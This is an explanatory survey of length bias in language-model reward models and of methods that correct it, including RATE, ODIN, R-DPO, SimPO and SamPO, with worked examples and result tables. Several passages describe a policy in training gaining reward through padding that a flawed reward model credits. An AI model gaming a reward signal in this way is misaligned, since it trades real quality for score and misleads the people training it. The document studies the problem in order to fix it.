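One study compared three estimates of how much length affects an answer's score. The first, naive estimate subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long answers, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two groups. The second, the single-rewrite estimate, compares each original answer with a rewritten version. This is better, but GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, also corrected typos and tidied sentences without being asked. If it turns a careless short answer into a polished long one, the estimate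 counts the reward for polish as a reward for length.

The third estimate, RATE, rewrites twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did in the test described above. GPT-4o lengthens a short answer and then shortens the result, and RATE ignores the original and compares the two rewritten versions:

$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, \text{long})\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, \text{long}), \text{short})\big)$$

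R is the reward and Re(y, long) is the lengthened version of answer y. If an answer starts out long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens it. GPT-4o has rewritten both versions in each comparison, so the polish it adds should cancel out when the differences are averaged.

To check RATE, Reber and colleagues tested it on a feature whose true effect should be about zero: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then estimated the vowel's effect on a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6 with its typos, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. The single-rewrite method compares the original with the first rewrite, so it would attribute a two-point loss to the vowel. RATE compares the two rewrites and finds no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from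 zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

In a second test, on length itself, the team replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, since length should not affect its output. They selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate of length's effect rose as this correlation strengthened. The RATE estimate stayed near zero, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below it.

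For some of the leading reward models of the time, naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than those from RATE. The team concluded that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models was designed to reduce length bias, among other biases. Its improvement was smaller under RATE than under the naive estimate, and it may have come to penalise complexity instead.

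The team also published eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of answers to questions from an online forum, with their rewrites and scores. When the original is compared with a rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019 points. The average difference between the two rewrites is 0.002 points, and the longer one scores higher in only five cases. Eight answers are too few for an estimate, but the difference between the two kinds of comparison is large.

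Polish cannot explain all of it, because four of the eight originals were long. For these, the polished version is the short one, so polish should have made the effect of length look smaller. In one case, the score fell from 0.137 to 0.113 when GPT-4o shortened the answer, then to 0.110 when it lengthened the answer again. Shortening may have removed something useful that the second rewrite could not restore. If so, RATE correctly excludes this loss from the effect of length.

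### When a rewrite changes more than length

RATE gives the right average if two assumptions hold. The first is that unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one. The second is that the effect of these changes on the reward does not depend on the answer's length, which would fail if, for example, polish raised the reward more in long answers than in short ones.

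The first assumption is hard to meet for length. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but it had to fill the extra space with something. One ELI5 answer listed the advantages of solid-state drives. The first was simply that smaller form factors were available. After GPT-4o lengthened the answer and then shortened it, this item also compared the drives with hard disks and mentioned compact devices. That addition survived the shortening, so it appears in both rewrites. But if GPT-4o adds content when lengthening and removes it when shortening, the content appears in only one rewrite, and RATE counts its value as an effect of length.

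In the worked example, suppose that 30% of what the rewriter adds is useful content. Each extra unit of length then adds 0.2 points of bias and 0.3 points of earned credit, so RATE's estimate would be 0.5, more than twice the true bias. This error would make the effect of length look too large, so it cannot explain why RATE's estimates are so small. Clumsy filler could explain them. If a reward model penalises repetition, repetitive filler lowers the score for a reason unrelated to length, and RATE would underestimate the bias.

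Reber and colleagues also show that removing a feature from answers that have it can have a substantially different effect from adding it to answers that lack it. A developer who wants to discourage padding in long answers should therefore look at what happens when those answers are shortened. The result would still not show how much the score changes per word, because RATE sorts answers only into longer and shorter. The developer would also have to record how many words each rewrite added or removed.

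Kim and colleagues check their rewrites more strictly. They sort answers into five classes by number of tokens and treat answers in the same class as equally long. To change only the length, they have a language model add or remove filler and repeated sentences, paraphrase, or change the format. A classifier then discards rewrites whose meaning has changed. If the reward model scored the longer answer higher but a rewrite reverses that ranking, they count the reversal as a sign of length bias. They label a pair biased when more than half of its rewrites reverse the ranking, and use these pairs to train a new reward model.

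However, the classifier checks only meaning, while graders also respond to other things, such as format. Soumik also tested judges on pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds features such as headings and bullet points. On the same scale as the padding scores above, four of the five judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76. A change of format could therefore reverse a preference even if length played no part. Kim and colleagues also compare a rewritten answer with an original one, so the effects of polish do not cancel as they do in RATE.

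### Why more preference labels do not settle it

Preference labels are plentiful, and a developer might hope that enough of them would reveal the split. They cannot if content and length always change together. Suppose that none of the answers in the worked example contains any padding, so that L = c. Then these three reward functions give every answer the same score:

$$c + 0.2L \qquad\quad 1.2c \qquad\quad 1.2L$$

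The first function has a mild length bias, the second has none, and the third ignores content altogether. All three predict every label equally well, so a million more pairs of the same kind would not help to choose between them. They differ only on padded answers, which were absent from the preference data. A policy in training can still produce such answers, and under the third function padding would earn the policy as much reward as content.

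Statisticians call the missing requirement positivity, or overlap. It means that every combination of the relevant features must occur in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use completeness and conciseness as an example of poor overlap, because complete answers usually need elaboration, so few are also concise. If two features always occur together, no method can separate their effects from the labels alone, and if they nearly always do, separating them may take a lot of data.

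To test how weak overlap affects a reward model, they used two other features, the marks for truthfulness and instruction-following that each answer has in the UltraFeedback dataset. They generated labels from a known formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained reward models on data in which the strength of the correlation between the two marks varied. The table shows the models' accuracy on new answers with the same correlation and on answers for which the correlation was negative.

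| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy barely changes on familiar data but drops by almost seven points on the other data, so a developer who ran only an ordinary test would miss the problem. The correlation between the two marks is 0.63 in the full dataset, so the third row is close to normal conditions. Length and completeness may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a reward model can lose accuracy well before two features become impossible to separate.

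*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes how a learned reward can predict unseen preferences almost perfectly by using features that merely accompany the ones people care about. Reinforcement learning then leads the policy to behave in ways that were absent from the data. In this new behaviour, the two sets of features no longer go together, and its true quality can be poor.

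Lamparth and colleagues argue that existing corrections for a single bias remove a regression coefficient, like the 0.7 above, without measuring the direct effect. Finding the direct effect would take experiments or strong assumptions that preference data cannot justify. The researchers distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The penalty may be too large, as 0.7 is when the bias is 0.2, and a smaller one would fix the problem. Or length may carry real information about quality, which the correction also removes.

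The second case can arise with a grader that cannot recognise content. Suppose its score is just 0.2L. The whole score is then length bias, and a perfect correction would remove all of it. But if content and padding have equal variances, the longer of two answers has more content 75% of the time, so the grader is right that often before the correction and can only guess afterwards. A smaller penalty would preserve its ranking but still reward padding. So even when a weak grader's bias is known exactly, it is unclear how much of it to remove.

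### What labels for completeness would add

Without further data, a developer can at least work out how the estimate depends on what is unknown, which statisticians call a sensitivity analysis. In the worked example, the slope of 0.7 is the sum of the true bias and the earned credit that typically comes with an extra unit of length:

| Assumed earned credit per unit of length | Implied length bias |
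|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 |

All five rows of the table fit the scores and lengths equally well. In the last row, the judge is biased against length even though longer answers get higher scores. But unless longer answers tend to have less useful content, the bias cannot be more than 0.7, and a larger penalty would be a mistake.

Labels for completeness could narrow the range. For each prompt, someone would list the points a good answer should cover and count how many each answer includes. The developer could then predict the score from completeness and length together. With perfect labels, this recovers the correct values in the worked example, one point per unit of content and 0.2 per unit of length.

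Imperfect labels leave part of the content unmeasured, so the estimate counts its effect as length bias. The estimated bias is 0.37 if the labels contain random errors with a variance of 0.25, and 0.53 if the errors vary as much as the content itself. Both improve on 0.7, but the developer would still penalise length too heavily. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that the same problem, known as omitted-variable bias, arises whenever a reward model misses a feature that influences preferences.

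An AI judge could supply the labels cheaply, but it might also have a length bias. If it overrated the completeness of longer answers by 0.2 per unit of length, completeness would account for the whole score in the worked example, and the estimated bias would be zero. People would therefore have to check at least a sample of the labels.

Researchers can instead construct answers whose completeness is known in advance, as Soumik did with padded and shortened versions. Such tests still need careful analysis and reporting. The padded answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, and an earlier analysis had confused the effect of length with that of position. A summary in the paper still describes all five judges as preferring brevity, which the corrected results contradict.

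Soumik's two tests used different sets of answers. A developer could learn more from three answers to each prompt, like A, B and C in the medicine example, because these would show the direct and total effects together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data this way, with researchers deliberately varying the features instead of relying on the answers users happen to receive.

Someone also has to check that the added content is true. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* examined judges of answers about images. The judges were more than 65% accurate overall on the original pairs. In 32% of those pairs, the more informative answer was not the better one, because correctness determined which answer was better. When the researchers raised the share of such pairs to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If the warning in answer B named a harmless drug instead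 of ibuprofen, a label that covers only completeness could still credit B for including an interaction.

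## What does each correction assume about length?

Few preference datasets record how complete each answer is, so a correction has to rely on an assumption about how length relates to quality. In the medicine question, A scored one point, the padded C scored two, and the more complete B scored three. A correction that worked would give C the same score as A and leave B one point ahead of both.

### Changing the preference data

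Developers can balance the pairs by length before they train a reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that sorts pairs into buckets by the difference in length between the two answers. Developers can then randomly discard pairs that the longer answer won until it wins half of the pairs in each bucket.

This amounts to a length penalty. Suppose the longer answer won n₊ pairs in a bucket and lost n₋, and the developer keeps only n₋ of its wins. In the remaining data, the odds that the longer answer wins any given comparison are lower by a factor of n₊/n₋. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is the difference between the two scores, so a reward model that fits the balanced data takes

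$$\ln\frac{n_+}{n_-}$$

points off the longer answer's lead. The table shows the result for three buckets with different mixtures of pairs.

| Pairs in the bucket | Longer answer wins before balancing | Points removed | B beats A afterwards | C beats A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All like C and A | 73% | 1.0 | 73% | 50% |
| Half of each kind | 81% | 1.4 | 64% | 40% |
| All like B and A | 88% | 2.0 | 50% | 27% |

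Balancing assumes that longer and shorter answers deserve to win equally often. That is true in the first bucket, where the longer answers add only padding. In the last bucket, half of the longer answers' lead is deserved, but balancing removes all of it. The implied penalty is largest where longer answers win most often, regardless of why they win.

Singhal and colleagues tried length balancing and other changes to the reward model's training data in 2023. According to *ODIN* (2024), a paper on a reward model that scores length and quality separately, these changes either made the reward model less accurate or left much of the correlation with length in place.

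Rewriting lets a developer treat each pair separately. Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. They set the original labels aside and had a 3-billion-parameter reward model score the answers. They then applied the rewriting test described above, with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter. By their criterion, 47% of the pairs showed length bias.

For the medicine question, the procedure would shorten B to the length of A. The shortened B would still contain the warning, so it should score two points and beat A. The pair would therefore not count as biased. A shortened C would contain no more than A. If it scored lower than A, the researchers would add a training pair with A as the chosen answer and the shortened C as the rejected one.

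They also had GPT-4o-mini make answers worse without changing their length, for example by removing details, and trained the reward model to prefer the originals. Unlike most other corrections, which only take credit away, a pair like this would give B credit for its warning over another 120-word answer that lacks it.

Kim and colleagues assume that an answer consists of content and length, that a language model can change one while preserving the other, and that a preference between two equally long answers reflects the quality of their content. Each assumption could fail for B. GPT-4o-mini might drop the warning while shortening the answer, and the classifier that checked for changes in meaning might miss the omission. It rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites that were supposed to keep their meaning, so either the rewriter was very reliable or the check was lenient. Even if the warning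 survives, the reward model might give the interaction too little weight and score A above the shortened B. The new label would then train it to favour the answer without the warning. The added pairs all contain answers of similar length, so none of them shows a longer answer winning because it is more complete.

A policy with 3 billion parameters had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama 2 7B Chat when it was trained with the new reward model, up from 19.0% with the old one. This win rate is statistically adjusted for answer length. The policy's answers were also 45% shorter. The reward model's accuracy stayed close to chance on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models, at 49% before and 51% after. On pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, but a reward model that always scored the shorter answer higher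 would get 100% on that test.

### Subtracting what length predicts

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that every score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

Nobody observes the two parts separately, so the team also assumes that the true reward does not depend on length. Under this assumption, long and short answers deserve the same score on average, and any trend in the average score with length must be bias.

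To find the trend, they use locally weighted regression. For each answer, the method takes other answers of similar length and fits a straight line to their scores, with the most weight on the closest lengths. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The height of the line at the answer's own length is the estimated bias, b̂. The corrected lead of one answer over another is

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \gamma\,\big(\hat b(|y_1|) - \hat b(|y_2|)\big)$$

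where γ is normally 1. If answers of 120 words score 1.5 points more on average than answers of 60 words, B keeps only half a point of its two-point lead over A. Fitting the line locally allows the slope to vary with length, but every local slope still mixes bias with the content that usually comes with extra words, like the slope of 0.7 in the worked example. The method also fits one trend to answers from all prompts together, so it can pick up differences between prompts.

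The team introduced γ for cases in which the assumption fails, such as a set of prompts that all ask for concise answers. A developer who believes that longer answers lead partly because they are better can set γ below 1. In the worked example, the right value would be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, but calculating it requires knowing the true bias.

On RewardBench, the correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from combining the correction with a length penalty. Always choosing the shorter answer would be right for 60% of the pairs in RewardBench, so the benchmark favours graders that prefer shorter answers. The average gain was highest at γ = 1.4, which subtracts 40% more than the estimated bias. On such a benchmark, an excessive correction can look like an improvement.

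Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to label preference pairs, then trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on them with DPO. Length-controlled win rates were 7 to 10 points higher than with uncorrected scores. The Llama answers became slightly shorter than before DPO, whereas training with uncorrected scores made them more than 20% longer.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct the reward model during its training and allow the bias to follow any curve. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small neural network, which receives only an answer's length, then learns to produce a number f(|y|) that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. In the last stage, the two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, and the reward model minimises

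$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(|y|)\big)\big|$$

Here ρ is the correlation over a batch of answers. The first term keeps the reward model accurate on the labels, and the second penalises scores that the small network can predict from length.

The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, declining slightly in places. Zhao and colleagues read this as the shape of the bias, but differences in content could produce the same shape. A 30-token answer to a medical question has probably left something out, whereas a 300-token answer may gain little from another 50. If so, the curve is steepest where extra words are most useful, and a more flexible fit removes more of the credit for them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that people often prefer more detailed answers, so true preferences may correlate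 with length.

When the corrected reward model was used with Qwen2.5 7B to pick the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%, and the average answer shrank from 148 to 125 tokens.

### Separate scores for length and quality

*ODIN* gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer the labellers chose:

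$$-\log \sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big)$$

A further term pushes the length head towards a perfect correlation with the number of tokens and the quality head towards none:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, |y|)\big| - \rho(r^L, |y|)$$

Another term keeps the two heads from using the same features of the answer. When the policy starts training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality head.

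The worked example, with its c units of content and p units of padding, shows what the developer may be discarding. If the two have equal variances, the only split that leaves the quality head uncorrelated with length is

$$1.2c + 0.2p = \underbrace{0.7\,(c + p)}_{\text{length head}} + \underbrace{0.5\,(c - p)}_{\text{quality head}}$$

The quality head gives the same damaged score as subtracting the regression slope, because discarding the length head also discards half the credit for content. ODIN computes its correlations separately for chosen and rejected answers, so in this example the quality head would keep slightly more of the credit. However, ODIN still assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated within each group.

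ODIN's developers tested the method on Vicuna 7B. Both GPT-4 and eight college students preferred policies trained on the quality head to policies of similar average length trained on an ordinary reward model. The students' guideline listed the user's intent, clarity and precision, directness and relevance, and efficiency and brevity, so completeness could count only as part of another criterion. In Kim and colleagues' later test with a 3-billion-parameter model, ODIN's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, below the 17.0% of the policy before reinforcement learning.

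The table compares the accuracy of ordinary and corrected reward models on human labels. The last column covers both kinds of pair.

| Reward model | Pairs where the chosen answer is longer | Pairs where the rejected answer is longer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*, Vicuna 7B | 86.8% → 82.4% | 39.3% → 45.4% | 70.1% → 69.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% | 70.1% → 69.8% |
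| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% | 66.4% → 67.3% |

All three corrections lower accuracy on the first kind of pair and raise it on the second. Zhao and colleagues argue that the reward model has lost no ability, because a program that always picked the longer answer would score 100% in the first column. That is fair for pairs like C and A, but the same column also includes pairs like B and A, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures which kind the corrected models now get wrong.

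ODIN applies the same rule to every prompt. Bu and colleagues' adaptive method instead reweights the reward according to the prompt.

### Requiring the same scores at every length

Zero correlation still permits a reward that rises up to a certain length and then falls. Wang and colleagues rule this out as well, by requiring the whole distribution of rewards to be the same at every length. They sort the answers into M bins by length and add a penalty for every difference between two bins:

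$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are.

In the unconditional version, each bin contains all the answers of a certain length. The conditional version treats chosen and rejected answers separately, so a long chosen answer should score like a short chosen one, and likewise for rejected answers. Suppose the labellers chose 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones, and the reward model gives one point to every chosen answer and none to the rejected ones. Long answers then average 0.7 points and short ones 0.3, which violates the unconditional requirement but meets the conditional one, because length makes no difference to the score within either group.

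The conditional version therefore lets B keep its lead over A if the labellers chose B, and does the same for C if they chose C because of length bias. The unconditional version removes the average advantage of long answers in both cases. A developer who trusts the labels has reason to choose the conditional version, while one who thinks longer answers win mostly through bias has reason to choose the unconditional one.

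Wang and colleagues tested both on Llama 3 8B in 2025. When they plotted win rate against length, the policies had higher win rates than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They also had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt, and shorter answers moved up the ranking as λ increased. They interpret this as a reduction in bias, but it would also occur if the reward model stopped giving credit for content.

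### Charging for length during training

Developers can also leave the reward model uncorrected and charge the policy for each token it writes. In reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,|y|\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

A fixed penalty per token assumes that every token should lower the score equally, whatever it says. It also requires a value of α that suits the reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character on many reward models, and it raised RewardBench scores by a little over two points on average. In another test, they measured how much a reward model's verdicts changed when chatbots were told to be concise or verbose. For one reward model with 7 billion parameters, this sensitivity stayed at 37.8%, so the penalty was too small to matter.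 For another of the same size, the penalty made the ranking of chatbots worse. *ODIN* reports that a penalty per token also improved its policies, but less than its two heads did.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derived R-DPO, the variant mentioned earlier, by putting the term α|y| into the reinforcement learning objective and repeating the derivation of DPO from there. The result is the usual loss with one addition:

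$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

When the chosen answer is longer, the added term is positive. The loss is then as low as if the policy had already learned part of the preference, and training on the pair changes the policy less. Let Δ be the policy's current lead for the chosen answer (the first two terms in the bracket) and d the number of extra tokens in it. The strength of the update is proportional to

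$$\sigma\big(-(\Delta + \alpha d)\big)$$

At the start of training, Δ is zero, so every pair in ordinary DPO has a strength of 0.50. Suppose that B and C are each 80 tokens longer than A. With α = 0.01, which Park and colleagues used for dialogues, the pairs with B or C chosen over A each have a strength of 0.31. A pair whose chosen answer is 80 tokens shorter has a strength of 0.69. The added term depends only on the two lengths, so it weakens the signal from every pair whose chosen answer is longer, whether the extra length is a warning or padding.

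With enough labels, the effect is the same as a flat penalty's. The policy's lead for B over A settles at the difference in their scores minus αd, which is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, and its lead for C over A settles at 0.2. In this example that is close to ideal. But the α of 0.05 that the team used for short summaries would take four points from B and teach the policy to prefer A.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Among policies with the same average length, the length term improved win rates by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The policies without the term had stayed short because of a much higher β, which also kept them close to the starting model and gave them less room to improve. At the same β, adding the length term shortened the answers but did not change win rates by a statistically significant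 amount.

### When the algorithm makes answers longer

In Park and colleagues' data, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries). Yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average. A mild bias in the labels can hardly explain that increase by itself.

Part of the cause may be arithmetic. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

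$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If training raises or lowers every token's log-probability by the same amount, the total change is twice as large for an answer with twice as many tokens. This happens even when the labels contain no length bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length in this way. It also presents a modified DPO that improved performance while shortening answers by 10% to 40%.

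Park and colleagues give a different explanation. They found little or no correlation between length and implicit reward on the training data, but on answers written by the trained policies, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. They conclude that the implicit reward, like a separate reward model, can go wrong on answers unlike those in the training data. The two explanations are compatible, since a sum over tokens can grow furthest in answers longer than any in the data.

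*SimPO* (2024) replaces the sum with an average. It also drops the comparison with the starting model, so the implicit reward is the average log-probability of a token, multiplied by β:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

where γ is now a margin by which the chosen answer should win. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, explains that the division by length is there to stop the policy from drifting towards longer but worse answers. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes another motive. DPO can rank the chosen answer first by its implicit reward while the policy is still more likely to write the rejected one, and SimPO's reward follows the policy's own probabilities more closely.

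*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) introduces SamPO, which keeps DPO's comparison with the starting model but counts equally many tokens from both answers. If the chosen answer has T_w tokens and the rejected one T_l, SamPO draws

$$T_m = \min(T_w, T_l)$$

tokens at random from each and adds up only those. For B and A, it would use all 80 tokens of A and a random half of B's 160.

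The next table compares the three ways of counting, leaving out β. It assumes that training has raised each token's log-probability by 0.01 in the text that all three answers share and in C's padding, and by 0.03 in B's warning.

| Answer | Sum over tokens (DPO) | Average per token | Expected sum of 80 sampled tokens (SamPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80 tokens | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| C, 160 tokens | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
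| B, 160 tokens | 3.2 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

The sum ranks C above A only because C has more tokens. Averaging and sampling both remove this lead. B stays ahead under both methods because its additional tokens gained more than the rest. Neither method subtracts anything for length, so correcting this kind of growth need not penalise content.

Both methods assume that the value of an answer lies in its average token. If the tokens in B's warning had gained only 0.005 each, B's average would fall to 0.0075, below A's, although its sum would still be higher. Because SimPO uses the probabilities themselves, predictable filler can also raise an answer's average, and an unexpected fact, such as the name of a drug, can lower it. This does B little harm during training, since the label still determines which answer becomes more likely, but it would matter if someone used the average to score new answers.

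*SimPO* reports better results than existing methods in all its training setups, without exploiting length bias. It used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and Huang and colleagues reused the models' answers in their experiments. SamPO's developers found that averaging and sampling removed the dependence on length about equally well, and chose sampling.

Neither method repairs a biased label, such as one that prefers C to A. To measure how much of the growth in length comes from the algorithm, a developer can train two policies on the same pairs, one with the sum and one with the average. The objective accounts for the difference in length between the two policies. If responses still grow longer with the average, the labels are a likely cause.

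### Correcting the labels or the objective

Labels can reflect the content of the two answers in a pair. Someone who reads both, or a judge with a list of points the answer should cover, can keep the label for B over A and remove the one for C over A. Kim and colleagues try to automate such decisions. Balancing also changes the data, but it discards pairs without regard to their content. Park and colleagues' term cannot distinguish the two pairs either. A developer could choose a smaller α for pairs in which the longer answer is more complete, but would need the same information about completeness that good labels require.

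The objective is easier to adjust. In Park and colleagues' method, a single number controls the strength of the correction, and setting it to zero restores ordinary DPO. The labels don't change, but every new value requires another training run. Corrected labels can also be quick to revise. Huang and colleagues recalculated about 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, while the DPO training that followed took two to three hours on eight GPUs. This works only if the developer has kept the original scores. Kim and colleagues' approach is harder to revise because it took about 945,000 rewritten pairs and a retrained reward model. If a developer publishes corrected pairs without the original labels, nobody else can undo the correction.

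The two approaches also pass on different mistakes. Suppose a correction lowers B's score just below A's. A developer who labels pairs by score would record A as the chosen answer, and DPO would make the warning less likely. A small error in the score thus reverses the label, and every policy trained on the data learns from the reversed label. With a length term in the objective, a pair that prefers B to A still pulls the policy towards B, but less strongly. The policy can still end up preferring A. If labellers chose A in 12% of such comparisons, those pairs gain weight as α grows and eventually outweigh the rest.

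Correcting the objective leaves wrong labels in the data. If answers grow longer because the objective adds up tokens, changing the sum is the safer remedy, because it doesn't require judging how much credit longer answers deserve. But when the labels cause the growth, only information about content can separate B from C.

| Method | What it assumes | Risk to a complete answer like B |
|---|---|---|
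| Balancing pairs by length | Longer and shorter answers deserve to win equally often | The implied penalty is largest where longer answers win on merit |
| Rewritten pairs (Kim and colleagues) | A language model can change length without changing content, and the reward model judges equally long answers by content | The rewrite drops the warning, or the reward model overlooks it, and the new label favours A |
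| Subtracting a local trend (Huang and colleagues) | True quality does not depend on length | B loses the credit for content that is typical of its length |
| Subtracting a fitted curve (Zhao and colleagues) | Any reward that length can predict is bias | The curve may be steepest where extra words add most content |
| Separate heads (*ODIN*) | Quality does not correlate with length | Credit for content goes to the length head, which the developer discards |
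| Independence, unconditional (Wang and colleagues) | Rewards should have the same distribution at every length | Complete answers lose their advantage as a group |
| Independence, conditional (Wang and colleagues) | The same, but separately for chosen and rejected answers | Lower if the labels are right, but bias in the labels remains |
| Penalty per token | Every token costs the same | If the penalty is too high, A beats B |
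| Length term in DPO (Park and colleagues) | The same, within each pair | Every pair that B wins against a shorter answer counts for less |
| Average per token (*SimPO*) | Value lies in the average token | Useful but less probable text lowers the average, though B pays no direct charge for length |
| Sampling tokens (SamPO) | A random sample represents the whole answer | Each update may miss part of the warning |

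## Do corrected reward models undervalue complete answers?

Some corrected reward models do undervalue complete answers. In the clearest case, from September 2026, a correction for length and formatting left a reward model choosing almost at random between a full, helpful answer and a short refusal. Most of the other evidence is weaker than it looks, because some tests score reward models against human labels that may favour length, and others use long answers that say little more than the short ones.

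### Letting the question decide how much length counts

Bu and colleagues trained four reward models on WebGPT, all built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. One had no correction, one learned from pairs balanced by length, and one used ODIN's separate heads for quality and length. The last was their own adaptive model, which keeps both heads and weights the length score according to the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

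Here q is the quality score, ℓ is the length score, and w is a weight that a small third head computes from the prompt x alone. All three heads train together on the preference labels. The loss separates the two scores much as ODIN's does. But ODIN discards ℓ before policy training, which amounts to setting w to zero for every prompt.

In the worked example with c units of content and p units of padding, the quality head was 0.5(c − p) and the length head was 0.7(c + p). Giving the length head a weight of 0 produces ODIN's damaged score, and a weight of 1 restores the judge's original 1.2c + 0.2p. At a weight of 5/7, the two heads add up to c, the correct score. But if the labels came from the biased judge, training would push the weight towards 1, because that predicts those labels best. So the adaptive model can learn that a question about garlic needs a shorter answer than a request for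 an explanation, but not that the labellers overvalue length on both.

The table shows the results on WebGPT. The last column is the plain average of accuracy on the two kinds of pair, calculated from the failure rates.

| Reward model | Correlation of score and length | Accuracy | Fails when the chosen answer is longer | Fails when the chosen answer is shorter | Average of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
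| Uncorrected | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 58.2% |
| Balanced pairs | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 59.2% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 61.5% |

Bu and colleagues conclude that balancing and ODIN overcorrect. Both methods lost accuracy, and both failed more than twice as often as the uncorrected model on "length-sensitive" pairs, where the researchers think people had good reason to want a longer answer.

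However, they classed a pair as length-sensitive whenever the labeller chose the longer answer and as length-neutral whenever the labeller chose the shorter one, regardless of the question. As with Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures, a reward model that stops favouring length will tend to get worse on the length-sensitive pairs and better on the length-neutral ones, even if the change is an improvement.

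Biased labels would tilt the comparison further. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 500 of 1,000 pairs, and the labellers wrongly choose it in another 57 because they like length. The longer answer then wins 55.7% of the pairs, as it does in WebGPT. A perfect grader would disagree with the labels on those 57 pairs, all of which would be "length-sensitive". It would be marked wrong on 10% of the length-sensitive pairs and none of the others, even though it doesn't undervalue any answer.

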